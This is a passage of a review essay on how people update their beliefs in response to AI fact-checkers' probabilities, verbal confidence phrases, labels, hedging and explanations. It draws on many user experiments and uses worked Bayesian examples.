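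After the correction, participants rated the claim on a scale from −3 (untrue) to +3 (true). Amaddio and colleagues combined participants' attitudes to gun control and their political ideology into a seven-point measure. Belief in the claim was 0.29 points higher for each step towards the liberal, pro-gun-control end, a correlation of 0.25. Trust in AI did not predict belief in the claim, but participants who trusted AI more expected the fact-checker to be more accurate and rated it as more reliable afterwards.

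In the second study, 1,072 people read the same claim and correction, and then learned that the fact-checker was either 67% or 97% accurate on public safety data. The higher figure lowered belief in the claim by about half a point and reduced the influence of people's stance from 0.43 points per step to 0.28 (p = 0.018). This time, the influence of stance also depended on trust in AI. It was 0.42 points per step among people with low trust, but only 0.13 among people with high trust. The first study tested only for an overall effect of trust, so it would have missed this pattern.

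Neither study asked people what they believed before the correction or had a group that saw no correction, so the results alone do not show whether people resisted the correction because of their stance or started out with different beliefs. Amaddio and colleagues offer a partial answer from their laboratory's earlier experiments, in which about 1,500 people saw the claim uncorrected. Among those people, attitudes to gun control correlated with belief in the claim at 0.44, compared with 0.34 after a correction from the "67% accurate" system and 0.23 after one from the "97% accurate" system. The corrections therefore seem to have narrowed the political gap, whereas in Manghi's experiment politics mattered more once the AI appeared.

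Bayes' rule also predicts that stance will matter less when the fact-checker is more accurate. Suppose one reader gives the claim an 80% chance of being true and another gives it 30%, and that the system is equally accurate on true and false claims. A "false" verdict from a 67% accurate system should lower their estimates to 66% and 17%, leaving them almost as far apart as before. The same verdict from a 97% accurate system should lower them to 11% and 1%. So a link between stance and belief after a correction is not by itself a sign of bias. But the more accurate system shrinks the gap by four-fifths in this example, and in the experiment it weakened the link by only about a third.

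Participants may not have fully believed the 97% figure. On average, they rated the reliability of the system with that figure at 4.99 out of 7, compared with 4.53 for the system with the lower figure.

Supporters of gun control also rated the fact-checker as less reliable than opponents did. Amaddio and colleagues point out that this could be Bayesian updating, although it looks like people discrediting a source because they dislike its conclusion. Suppose both readers in the example think the system is equally likely to be 67% or 97% accurate. After it calls the claim false, the reader who started at 80% should put the chance that it is 97% accurate at only 35%, because they would expect a more accurate system to call the claim true. The reader who started at 30% should put it at 55%. Judging an unfamiliar system by prior beliefs about guns is reasonable to the extent that those beliefs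 rest on knowledge.

### One AI prediction and a crowd

On social media, people also see how others have reacted to a story, and those others may have seen the same AI label. In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model this as a sequence of people who each judge whether a story is true. Each person has a private impression, the AI's prediction of "real" or "fake", and the judgments of everyone earlier in the sequence.

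Suppose private impressions are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 60% of the time, and the AI classifies a story as real. If the first person's impression is that the story is fake, the odds that it is real are 1.5 × 3/7, or about 0.64, so they should judge it fake. If their impression is that the story is real, they should judge it real. Everyone who comes later can therefore infer the first person's private impression from their judgment.

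If the first person judges the story "real", the second person starts from odds of 3.5 to 1 that it is. Even if their own impression is that the story is fake, the odds fall only to 1.5 to 1, so they should still answer "real". The same holds for everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people keep agreeing but their judgments no longer add evidence.

If the AI is right 75% of the time, the cascade starts immediately. Its prediction gives odds of 3 to 1 that the story is real, and a contrary private impression lowers them only to about 1.3 to 1, so even the first person should follow the AI. A thousand people could then agree that the story is real without adding any evidence to the AI's prediction. Lu and colleagues use the term "Gateway" for the point at which the AI becomes as accurate as a private impression.

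They compared this benchmark with data from an experiment published in 2022, in which people judged 480 sequences of 11 news stories. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw the AI's prediction before forming an impression, and in the rest they recorded an impression before seeing it. The AI was right on 75% of the stories, but people's own impressions were right on only 51.5%. If participants had known both figures, all of them should have followed the AI.

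People followed the AI much less than that. The first person in a sequence agreed with it about 65% of the time, and this rate did not rise towards 100% later in the sequence. All 11 people agreed with the AI in only 4% of sequences when they saw it first and 12% when they saw it second. The majority was right in 71% of sequences when the AI was right, but in only 33% to 38% when it was wrong. These figures imply that the majority was right about 61% or 62% of the time, compared with roughly 54% without the AI and 75% for anyone who always copied it.

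Lu and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave each source, on the log-odds scale. Among participants who recorded an impression first, the AI's prediction counted for about half as much as their own impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). Based on the measured accuracies, it should have counted for about 18 times as much as their own impression. The AI's prediction had the same influence as one answer leading the other by about 3.5 earlier judgments, or by about 6 when people saw the AI's prediction first.

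People may have given the AI little weight because they misjudged its accuracy or their own. Someone who thought that their own impressions were 70% accurate and the AI 60% accurate would give the AI about half the weight of an impression. Reluctance to change an answer they had just recorded may also explain some of the weight people gave their own impressions. Participants differed widely. About 46% gave their own impression much more weight than the AI, about 20% gave the AI at least as much weight, and the model could not clearly classify the rest.

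The independence assumption is also doubtful here. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% on some stories to 100% on others, and about a third of sequences went against the AI whether or not it was right. People probably shared first impressions of particular stories, perhaps because some false stories looked convincing to almost everyone. Earlier judgments would then provide less independent evidence than the model assumes.

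Other people's reactions do not always affect what people believe. Hoq and colleagues randomly varied the likes, shares and comments displayed with each headline and found no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headline was (p = 0.19). One possible reason is that a like is weak evidence of whether the person who clicked it thought the story was true, whereas participants in the cascade experiment saw explicit judgments about truth.

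### Whether weak signals deserve to be ignored

People do not generally ignore weak evidence. In the card experiments by Augenblick and colleagues, participants responded to very weak signals as if they were about twice as strong as they were. When participants could buy signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. However, these participants knew exactly how the decks differed, so they could work out how much evidence each card gave, while Manghi's participants had no such information about the AI.

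A reader who doesn't know how accurate a system is has reason to respond less to all its numbers, but usually not to ignore the ones near 50%. Suppose a reader with no other evidence thinks there is an even chance that the AI's probabilities are calibrated and an even chance that they are unrelated to the truth. If half of all claims are true and both kinds of system give each number equally often, the reader should be 55% confident in a claim the AI rates at 60%, and about 73% confident in one it rates at 95%.

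A cut-off makes sense if the reader suspects that the system gives middling numbers when it has no information. The system might give 60% to every story it can't find anything about, and 5% or 95% only when it finds good sources. "60%" would then mean little more than "unknown". A reader who has never seen the system's record can't rule this out.

A reader can also appear to ignore weak signals while using them correctly, because a true-or-false answer changes only when a belief crosses 50%. In the first two phases of Manghi's experiment, participants were right more than 80% of the time without any help. Being right 82% of the time corresponds to evidence of about 4.5 to 1. A reader whose own evidence favours "false" that strongly should keep answering "false" unless a fully trusted AI puts the probability of truth above 82%. That threshold is close to the upper end of Manghi's wider range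 for weak signals, so what looks like partial mistrust could be full trust combined with good evidence of one's own. Researchers would need to ask participants for probabilities to distinguish the two.

Ignoring weak signals reduces a reader's accuracy most when the reader has no other information, because following even a calibrated "60%" is better than guessing.

Crowds can lose more accuracy by trusting a poor AI too much than by trusting a good one too little. Lu and colleagues simulated crowds whose private impressions were 70% accurate. When people gave too much weight to an AI that was only 55% accurate, the share of crowds that settled on the right answer fell from about 77% to 55%. By their formula, giving too little weight to a 90% accurate AI lowers that share only from 90% to 86%. Underweighting an 80% accurate AI raises the share from 80% to 83%, because people's own impressions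 can then correct the AI's mistakes.

That benefit depends on people having useful impressions. If their impressions are 51.5% accurate, as in the 2022 experiment, the same formula implies a crowd that underweights a 75% accurate AI will settle on the right answer only 60% of the time.

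## Words in place of numbers

Most AI assistants express uncertainty in words such as "probably" or "it's unlikely that", or only through a confident or hesitant tone. Words can replace a truth probability if readers take them to mean roughly the number they stand for and then change their beliefs about as much as that number warrants. Experiments have found problems with both.

### What number a phrase stands for

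Language models mostly interpret common probability phrases the way people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 phrases expresses. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz compiled from 20 studies of human readers. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people did, and most of their numbers were close to the human averages.

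The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The human figure is an average of differing interpretations, as some people take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. If an assistant uses "possible" for a claim it rates at 50%, many readers will think the claim is probably false.

The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other phrases. The human averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' averages add up to about 96%. Someone who reads "unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to imagine a smaller chance than the number the model gives for that word. The studies of people are more than three decades old, so the gap may have changed.

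All these numbers are for phrases on their own. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same phrase a higher number when it was attached to a statement the model itself rated as true. People did this too, but much less.

Converting a number into words also loses some precision. Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number to put into words, then asked it in a separate query to turn those words back into a number. The result differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Some small models did no better than answering "50" every time, which would give an average error of 25 points. For the better models, words are precise enough to distinguish 60% from 80%. But the same model both wrote and interpreted the words, and a human reader may interpret them differently.

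A phrase can also mislead a reader who understands it correctly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities people assign to 115 phrases, including 92% for "almost certain", 85% for "very likely" and 66% for "likely". They then had GPT-4o answer science questions using such phrases, and calculated the probabilities that best predicted which of its answers were right. These were 68% for "almost certain", 36% for "very likely" and zero for "likely".

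These figures describe GPT-4o's record on one set of questions, so they don't show what number the model would give for each phrase if asked. Still, a reader who took GPT-4o's "very likely" to mean 85% would have been badly overconfident.

Developers could reduce the mismatch in meaning by choosing phrases according to how people read them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) sorts a model's confidence into ranges and assigns each range a phrase, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. This helps only to the extent that the model's underlying confidence is accurate.

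### A label that gives only a direction

Many labels leave out the strength of the evidence. Kovach and colleagues studied how people respond to such labels, using a task about age, not claims. They showed 160 photographs of faces to each of 377 people in the United States. For each photograph, participants used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. The researchers dropped the few rounds in which time ran out, which left 60,252 pairs of prior and posterior beliefs.

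The assistant displayed "More likely Over 21" whenever an age-recognition model put the chance above 50%, so the same words could stand for 51% or 99%. On average, though, the label was useful evidence. It appeared for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, making it 2.75 times as likely to appear for someone over 21. The opposite label was 4 times as likely to appear for someone under 21.

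Participants left their belief unchanged 78.6% of the time. When the label confirmed a firm belief (a prior of at least 90% for "over", for example), the average change was under one point. When it contradicted a firm belief, participants who had put the chance of "over" at 10% or less raised it by 29 points after "More likely Over 21", and those who had put it at 90% or more lowered it by 20 points after "More likely Under 21". Those who leaned only slightly against the label moved by about eight points.

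Kovach and colleagues also estimated that, on average, people did not change their belief after "More likely Over 21" if their prior was above 62%, or after "More likely Under 21" if it was below 31%. People may have treated the label as a statement to agree or disagree with. Someone who already thinks there is a 75% chance that a person is over 21 would agree that "over" is more likely and see no reason to revise. But if the assistant's evidence is independent of theirs, they should move to 89% under Bayes' rule.

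To describe this behaviour, Kovach and colleagues compared three rules:

- **Weighted Bayes' rule.** This is Grether's version, in which the label and the prior each carry their own weight. The estimated weights were 0.51 on the label and 0.78 on the prior, with a small general pull towards "over 21".
- **The contraction rule.** People average their prior with a fixed belief that the label brings to mind. After "More likely Over 21", the best fit was 70% of the prior plus 30% of a belief of 85%.
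- **Inertial updating.** People whose prior already agrees with the label stay where they are. Everyone else averages their prior with the nearest belief that fits the label, which is 50%. The estimated weight on the prior was 0.44.

The table applies these estimates to three people who see "More likely Over 21".

| Prior belief | Bayes' rule | Weighted Bayes' rule | Contraction rule | Inertial updating | Participants' average |
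|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 29% | 32% |
| 45% | 69% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 53% |
| 75% | 89% | 82% | 78% | 75% | about 75% |

The weighted Bayes' rule captured 42% of the predictable variation in people's updates, compared with 91% for each of the other two. It does badly because it works on odds, so someone near 0% or 100% needs very strong evidence to move far. The rule therefore predicts the largest changes for people in the middle and small ones at the extremes. But when the label contradicted participants, those at the extremes moved more than those in the middle, and no plausible choice of weights reproduces that.

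The large movements from extreme priors may be more sensible than they look, because people often overstate their certainty, as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers did. If someone sets the slider at 2.5% but their evidence justifies 20%, they should move to 41% under Bayes' rule after "More likely Over 21". But overstated certainty probably doesn't explain everything. When Kovach and colleagues treated answers of 0% and 100% as less extreme beliefs, the weighted Bayes' rule still fitted worse than the alternatives.

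The averages also combine people who update their beliefs differently. When Kovach and colleagues fitted the rules to each participant separately, they estimated that the weighted Bayes' rule described about a third of participants, and that a version of inertial updating with personal thresholds described the other two-thirds better.

### Why information about accuracy changed so little

About half of the participants also learned how accurate the assistant was. The instructions gave its overall accuracy as about 76%, and each message came with its success rates for people over and under 21. Participants could use these figures to apply Bayes' rule if they treated the assistant's evidence as independent of their own. But they updated almost the same way as participants without this information, and their final judgments were no more accurate.

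One reason is that participants learned little from the accuracy figures. At the end of the experiment, those who had never seen the figures guessed an accuracy of 67% on average, and those who had seen them gave 68%. In the study by Amaddio and colleagues, where accuracy information did change beliefs, the two versions of the fact-checker differed in accuracy by 30 points. Kovach and colleagues also found that people who rated the assistant as more accurate gave its label more weight, so opinions about accuracy seem to matter when they differ.

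An average success rate also doesn't show how reliable the assistant is in a particular case. A participant who is sure that a face belongs to a teenager needs to know how often the assistant is right about similar faces, and whether it looks at the same features as the participant. An exact probability for each face would provide part of this information.

Participants missed out on a good deal of accuracy by changing their answers so little. They were right on 61.8% of faces before seeing the label and 66.2% afterwards, while the assistant was right on 76.3%. The study's design may partly explain why they changed so little. Leaving the slider alone was the quickest way to get through 160 faces, participants typically finished both answers in seven seconds, and the message included a reminder that they did not have to change anything.

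It is also unclear whether using words instead of numbers causes this pattern. Kovach and colleagues reanalyzed data from the radiology experiment, in which doctors saw numerical probabilities. Those doctors also moved furthest from firm priors that the AI contradicted when the AI was fairly certain. Using a few categories instead of exact values doesn't necessarily reduce performance either. Fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did just as well with three possible numbers as with the full range, although each of those numbers showed how strong the evidence was, which "more likely" does not.

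### Hedges and confident language

Chatbots often convey confidence only through tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested how much tone affects beliefs, with 304 people in the United States. Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a scale from 0% to 100%, read an AI-written response, and judged again. Hedged responses contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", assertive ones contained words such as "undoubtedly", and neutral ones contained neither. The responses also varied in detail, from a single fact and source to several facts, sources and statistics.

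The researchers measured two kinds of change. A belief switch means the person crosses the midpoint, for example from thinking a claim is probably false to thinking it is probably true. A belief shift is the number of points the person moves towards the AI's position, and it is negative if they move away. Someone who goes from 30% to 45% after the AI supports a claim has a shift of 15 points but no switch. Someone who goes from 45% to 60% has the same shift and also a switch.

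The table shows the results across both tasks. The middle column uses the position the AI actually took, and the last column uses the position participants thought it took.

| Change in belief | By the AI's actual position | By its perceived position |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Already agreed and became more certain | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Still disagreed but became less certain | 9.0% | 9.6% |
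| Did not change | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI | 19.3% | 12.2% |

Participants moved their beliefs away from the AI's position after almost a fifth of its responses, often because they had misread the response. They misidentified the AI's position 9.8% of the time, and in 75% of those cases they moved away from it, compared with 13% of cases when they understood it. Misread responses therefore account for nearly 40% of all the moves away.

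Participants misread responses in all three tones about equally often, so hedging does not seem to cause misreading. Participants may have misread some responses because the AI did not say directly whether the claim was true. For a claim about the 2016 Olympics, for example, it named the host city and left participants to work out whether that supported the claim.

Hedging made people more likely to move away from the AI. They did so after about 23% of hedged responses, 18% of neutral ones and 17% of assertive ones. One passage in Wu and colleagues' paper reports the opposite effect, with a rate of 45.1% for assertive responses, but this cannot be right. The paper counts 553 moves away after hedged responses, 429 after neutral ones and 425 after assertive ones, out of roughly 2,430 responses in each group.

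Some of these moves may be reasonable. Someone who is 95% sure of a claim might read "I'm not sure, but it might be true", assume that the AI has seen all the evidence they have and more, and lower their belief to 85%. Wu and colleagues would count this as moving away from the AI, because it nominally supported the claim, but if the person thought the AI meant "about 60%", they would be moving toward its estimate.

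Tone also affected how far people moved overall. The average shift was 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after assertive ones. Neutral responses caused significantly more switches than hedged ones, but assertive responses did not. Wu and colleagues suggest that an overconfident tone may put people off. The evidence is thin, because they did not report a direct test of assertive against neutral responses.

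So people respond to hedges in roughly the right way, by changing their beliefs less. It is impossible to say whether they adjust by the right amount, because the phrases weren't based on any probability. The AI was right about every factual claim, whatever its tone. Participants' accuracy on those claims rose from 63% to 80%, and hedges that made them less willing to follow the AI could only lower it. The same reluctance would have helped if the hedges had appeared mainly on wrong answers.

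The researchers also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Since the AI was always right, this rule tends to remove people who ignored the AI. But ten people out of 320 can't have changed the averages much.

### Percentages and labels compared

A more direct way to find out whether words lose information is to show some people words and others percentages. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, did this with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong. Below or within the answer, participants saw one of the following:

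- a label reading high or low confidence;
- a percentage, which was 85% for high confidence and 30% for low;
- the high or low rating in a more prominent chat bubble;
- icons for the answer's sources;
- source icons together with a sentence that suggested high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach";
- no indicator.

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 and how much they would trust the chatbot. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

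High confidence raised perceived accuracy only slightly, to 3.77 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. The gap did not differ significantly between formats, so there is no sign that people distinguished 85% from 30% better than "high" from "low". If people had fully adopted the percentages, and the scale mapped linearly onto probability, the gap for percentages would have been about 2.2 points. Accuracy ratings are not probabilities, but such a small gap makes it unlikely that people took the stated confidence at face value.

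Participants had some reason to discount the displayed confidence. They saw a single answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, with no record of how often its "85%" answers were right. They could also judge the content for themselves, and they rated correct answers slightly higher than wrong ones (3.78 against 3.63). The displayed confidence carried no information about correctness, because the researchers assigned it without regard to whether the answer was right.

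The formats made little difference. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 3.66 for the chat bubble and the percentage to 3.79 for source icons, and no two formats differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. Trust was highest with the confidence label, followed by source icons. Both scored significantly higher than the percentage, but the differences were small, and no format differed significantly from showing nothing.

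A lower average rating for percentages could mean that people understood them, so it doesn't show that percentages make people distrustful. Half of the people in the percentage group saw "30%", which is a specific warning that the answer is probably wrong, while "low confidence" could mean many things. The source icons had no low-confidence version, so nobody in that group saw a warning.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the format no longer had a significant effect on trust. Among participants who had seen an indication of confidence, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. With right and wrong answers combined, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after high confidence and 0.41 after low confidence.

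People also interpret percentages differently. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, aged 16 to 29, about designs like these. Most preferred percentages because the numbers seemed more exact, but participants disagreed about what they measured. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

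Eight people are too few to show how common each interpretation is. But if many people share this confusion, readers may not take "85% confident" beneath a long answer as a truth probability, even when the number is calibrated. A statement such as "this claim has an 81% chance of being true" is harder to misread because it specifies the claim and what the number measures.

### When the assistant gives reasons

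Chatbots usually explain their answers, and reasons can move people more than a verdict alone. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, more detailed responses made people switch more often and moved them an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI. The detailed responses to factual claims always supported the right answer, but an assistant can also give convincing reasons for a wrong one.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. Some saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others saw a verdict followed by "because" and an explanation written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Everyone received a mixture of right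 and wrong feedback and learned this only at the end.

Wrong verdicts misled people even without an explanation, raising belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowering belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a wrong explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72, making each effect more than 40% larger.

Danry and colleagues also report that wrong explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest this may be because wrong explanations are more novel or surprising. A simpler possibility is that wrong feedback contradicts people more often. People who can already partly tell true headlines from false ones will usually agree with honest feedback, which leaves their ratings little room to change. Kovach and colleagues found the same difference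 between confirmation and contradiction with labels that contained no explanation. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that explanations persuade.

Giving more weight to a verdict that comes with reasons is sensible if the reasons are usually sound, or if readers can tell when they are not. Participants could only partly tell when the reasons were unsound. Some of the wrong explanations were logically invalid, so the verdict would not follow even if the explanation were true. For false headlines, these explanations produced belief ratings 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, about as much as an explanation had added. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant.

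People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a wrong explanation. However, they rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

The researchers had GPT-3 write several explanations for each headline and used only those that were closest to the headline and least repetitive. Current models write much more coherent explanations than GPT-3 did, so their wrong ones probably contain fewer logical gaps for readers to notice.

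## "Likely true" against "likely false"

In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, wrong verdicts lowered belief in true headlines more than twice as much as they raised belief in false ones. This difference alone does not establish that people are biased to take "false" more seriously than "true", because someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly will often change their belief much more in one direction than the other.

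### Why unequal movements need not be a bias

In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 65.4% of the statements were true. Suppose a person gives one of them a 70% chance of being true. This is slightly above the base rate, so the person's own evidence is weak, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.23. If a calibrated assistant then states 24%, the correct odds are 0.24/0.76 × 1.23 = 0.39, a probability of 28%. If it states 81%, the correct odds are 0.81/0.19 × 1.23 = 5.26, a probability of 84%. The table shows both updates and the one for 57%, the third number participants saw in one of the experiment's conditions.

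| Assistant's number | Correct posterior | Update, in points | Update, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 28% | −42 | −1.79 |
| 57% | 62% | −8 | −0.35 |
| 81% | 84% | +14 | +0.81 |

The fall after 24% is three times as large as the rise after 81%, for two reasons. The first is that a person at 70% has more room to fall than to rise. If half of all claims were true and the assistant stated either 20% or 80%, this person should fall 33 points to 37% after 20%, and rise 20 points to 90% after 80%. These changes are equal in log-odds.

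The other reason is the base rate. When about two-thirds of claims are true, hearing 24% is much more unusual than hearing 81%, so it is stronger evidence. Converting beliefs to log-odds does not remove this difference, as the last column shows. To remove it, a researcher also has to measure each number from the base rate instead of from 50%.

The base rate can even change whether a person should become more or less confident. An assistant that states 57% is calling the claim more likely true than false, but a person at 70% should still become less confident, because 57% is below what they would expect for a typical claim. An experiment that sorted numbers into "likely true" and "likely false" at 50% would count this correct response as a change in the wrong direction.

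On average, though, the falls and rises in belief cancel. If the assistant gave only 24% and 81%, a person at 70% should expect to see 24% about a quarter of the time. A one-in-four chance of a 42-point fall balances a three-in-four chance of a 14-point rise. If they did not balance, the person could predict which way their belief would move and should have moved it already.

Raw movements are therefore a poor guide to fairness. Someone who moved 14 points in either direction might look even-handed, but they would be giving full weight to the 81% and only about a third to the 24%. Someone who fell to 40% after the lower number and rose to 80% after the higher one would have moved three times as far downwards, but the weights would be nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.66.

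A mistake about the base rate can also look like a preference for good news. Suppose the person counts the base rate twice by multiplying the assistant's odds by their own odds of 70 to 30. They would end at 42% after the low number and 91% after the high one. Compared with Bayes' rule, they would give "likely false" about 0.6 times its proper weight and "likely true" about 1.8 times, even if they didn't care whether the claim was true.

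An asymmetry is therefore evidence of bias only if it remains after accounting for the prior and the base rate. When an assistant gives verdicts, researchers also need to know how often it gives each one for true claims and for false claims, because one verdict can be much stronger evidence than the other.

### Verdicts from an early ChatGPT

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the verdicts differed greatly in strength. They came from GPT-3.5, the model behind an early version of ChatGPT. The 2,159 participants, all in the United States, saw the same 40 political headlines. Half were true and half were false, and each half was split evenly by which party the headlines favoured. One group answered yes or no when asked if each headline was accurate, and another when asked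 if they would share it. Within each group, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's assessment, some could click to see it, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It was much less accurate on the 20 true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers for 13. The table compares people who always saw these assessments with people who saw only the headlines.

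| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in the share who believed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |

Only two changes in belief were statistically significant, and both made people's beliefs less accurate. Together they account for about 3.5 points of a 4.5-point fall in discernment, although the overall fall was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, a fall of 10.0 points to a rise of 0.9). Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. Belief in true headlines rose by about 16 points, and belief in false headlines barely changed.

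The increased belief in false headlines marked "unsure" matches how a reader who knew ChatGPT's record would have responded. ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and only 10% of the false ones, so "unsure" was 6.5 times as likely to appear on a true headline. It was therefore stronger evidence of truth than "false" was of falsehood, since "false" was 4.5 times as likely to appear on a false headline. That reader could have treated "unsure" as "probably true" and judged 34 of the 40 headlines correctly from ChatGPT's verdicts alone.

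Participants did not know the record and did not act as though they had guessed it, since their belief in the 13 true headlines marked "unsure" did not change significantly. Belief in the false headlines marked "unsure" rose, perhaps partly because ChatGPT's unsure responses often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support. But only two false headlines were marked "unsure", so the rise may reflect those two stories more than the effect of uncertainty in general.

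The small numbers matter less for the finding that "false" verdicts lowered belief in true headlines, because Danry and colleagues found the same thing with other headlines. It is harder to explain why the 18 correct "false" verdicts had so little effect. Most people may have already doubted those headlines. Fact-checks written by people barely lowered belief in them either.

When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment of a headline, belief in false headlines was much higher among those who opened it, by 29 points even when ChatGPT correctly called the headlines false. The assessments probably did not cause this, because people who had to see the same assessments showed no such rise. People may be more likely to check a headline they already half believe, or people who open many checks may believe more headlines in general.

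### Labels in a messaging app

In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, the verdict depended on how much information ChatGPT had about each story. Lim and Perrault (2024), in *Fact Checking Chatbot*, instead assigned the labels "true" and "false" equally often to true and false headlines, so half of the labels were wrong. They showed 527 residents of Singapore 16 headlines, mostly about Covid-19 and government policy, in screenshots that imitated a WhatsApp conversation with a fact-checking chatbot. The screenshots attributed each label to the government, the newspaper *The Straits Times*, an AI system or nobody, and participants rated each headline from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

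Overall, people judged 61% of the headlines labelled "true" to be true and 63% of those labelled "false" to be false. The two rates did not differ significantly. People judged only 37% of the headlines labelled "false" to be true, so the labels made a difference of 24 percentage points. Because every headline had a label, the experiment cannot show how much of that difference came from "true" labels raising belief and how much from "false" labels lowering it.

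Whether people followed "true" or "false" labels more often depended on the label's source. When the label came from an AI system, people's judgments matched it 71% of the time if it read "true" and about 65% of the time if it read "false". When the screenshot named no source, the figures were 56% for "true" and about 66% for "false". Naming an AI as the source thus made "true" labels considerably more convincing but made little difference to "false" labels. (Lim and Perrault's text gives 48% and 47% for the two "false" figures, but these cannot be right because they contradict the paper's own averages, which imply 65% and 66%.)

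A "false" label may make readers careful even when it names no source, while they may rely on a "true" label only if they trust whoever checked the story. That would not explain why participants' judgments matched the government's labels least often (58%, compared with 68% for AI), even though they said they trusted the government most. Many of the headlines were about the government's own conduct, and Lim and Perrault suggest that people may have seen an AI as the more neutral judge of those.

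Based on the reported averages, people judged about 72% of true headlines to be true when the label said "true" and 44% when it said "false", a difference of 28 points. For false headlines, the shares were about 50% and 30%, a difference of 20 points. The labels seem to have had more influence on judgments of true headlines, but there were only eight headlines of each kind, so the gap could come from the particular stories.

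### Chatbots with a political slant

A more recent study, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), found a similar difference with much better AI. Its two experiments involved 705 Americans and used chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. Participants rated their trust in each of eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed the headline with a chatbot for as long as they liked, and rated it again. The chatbot began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, then gave reasons and sources. One version took a left-leaning view and drew on left-leaning news outlets, and another did the same for the right. Participants used both versions in the first experiment and chose one in the second.

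The chatbots correctly judged 85% to 91% of the false headlines and 80% to 91% of the true ones, depending on the version and the experiment. Their "true" and "false" verdicts were therefore roughly equally strong evidence, unlike those from the early ChatGPT. The table gives the average change in trust.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
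| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, the verdicts "true" and "false" moved trust by almost the same amount in opposite directions. For false headlines, a "false" verdict moved trust two to three times as far as a "true" verdict. The difference in trust between the two verdicts was about 1.9 to 2.1 points for true headlines and 1.1 to 1.2 points for false ones.

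Participants' different starting beliefs cannot easily explain this. They trusted false headlines less than true ones before they spoke to the chatbot. Suppose a reader gives true headlines a 60% chance of being true and false ones 25%, and that the chatbot's verdicts are right 90% of the time. Under Bayes' rule, a "false" verdict on a false headline should lower belief by 21 points, while a wrong "true" verdict should raise it by 50, because it is much more surprising. Instead, participants changed their beliefs least when the chatbot wrongly told them that a false headline was true.

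Their caution may have been justified. Each verdict came with reasons and links, and the case for a false claim may often have been weaker than the case for a true one. Participants could notice the weaker case or ask a question that exposed it. But the comparison is limited because the wrong verdicts were the chatbot's own mistakes. The false headlines it called true may have been unusual stories that many people already found plausible, leaving less room for trust to rise. The experiments also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change could come from thinking about a headline again.

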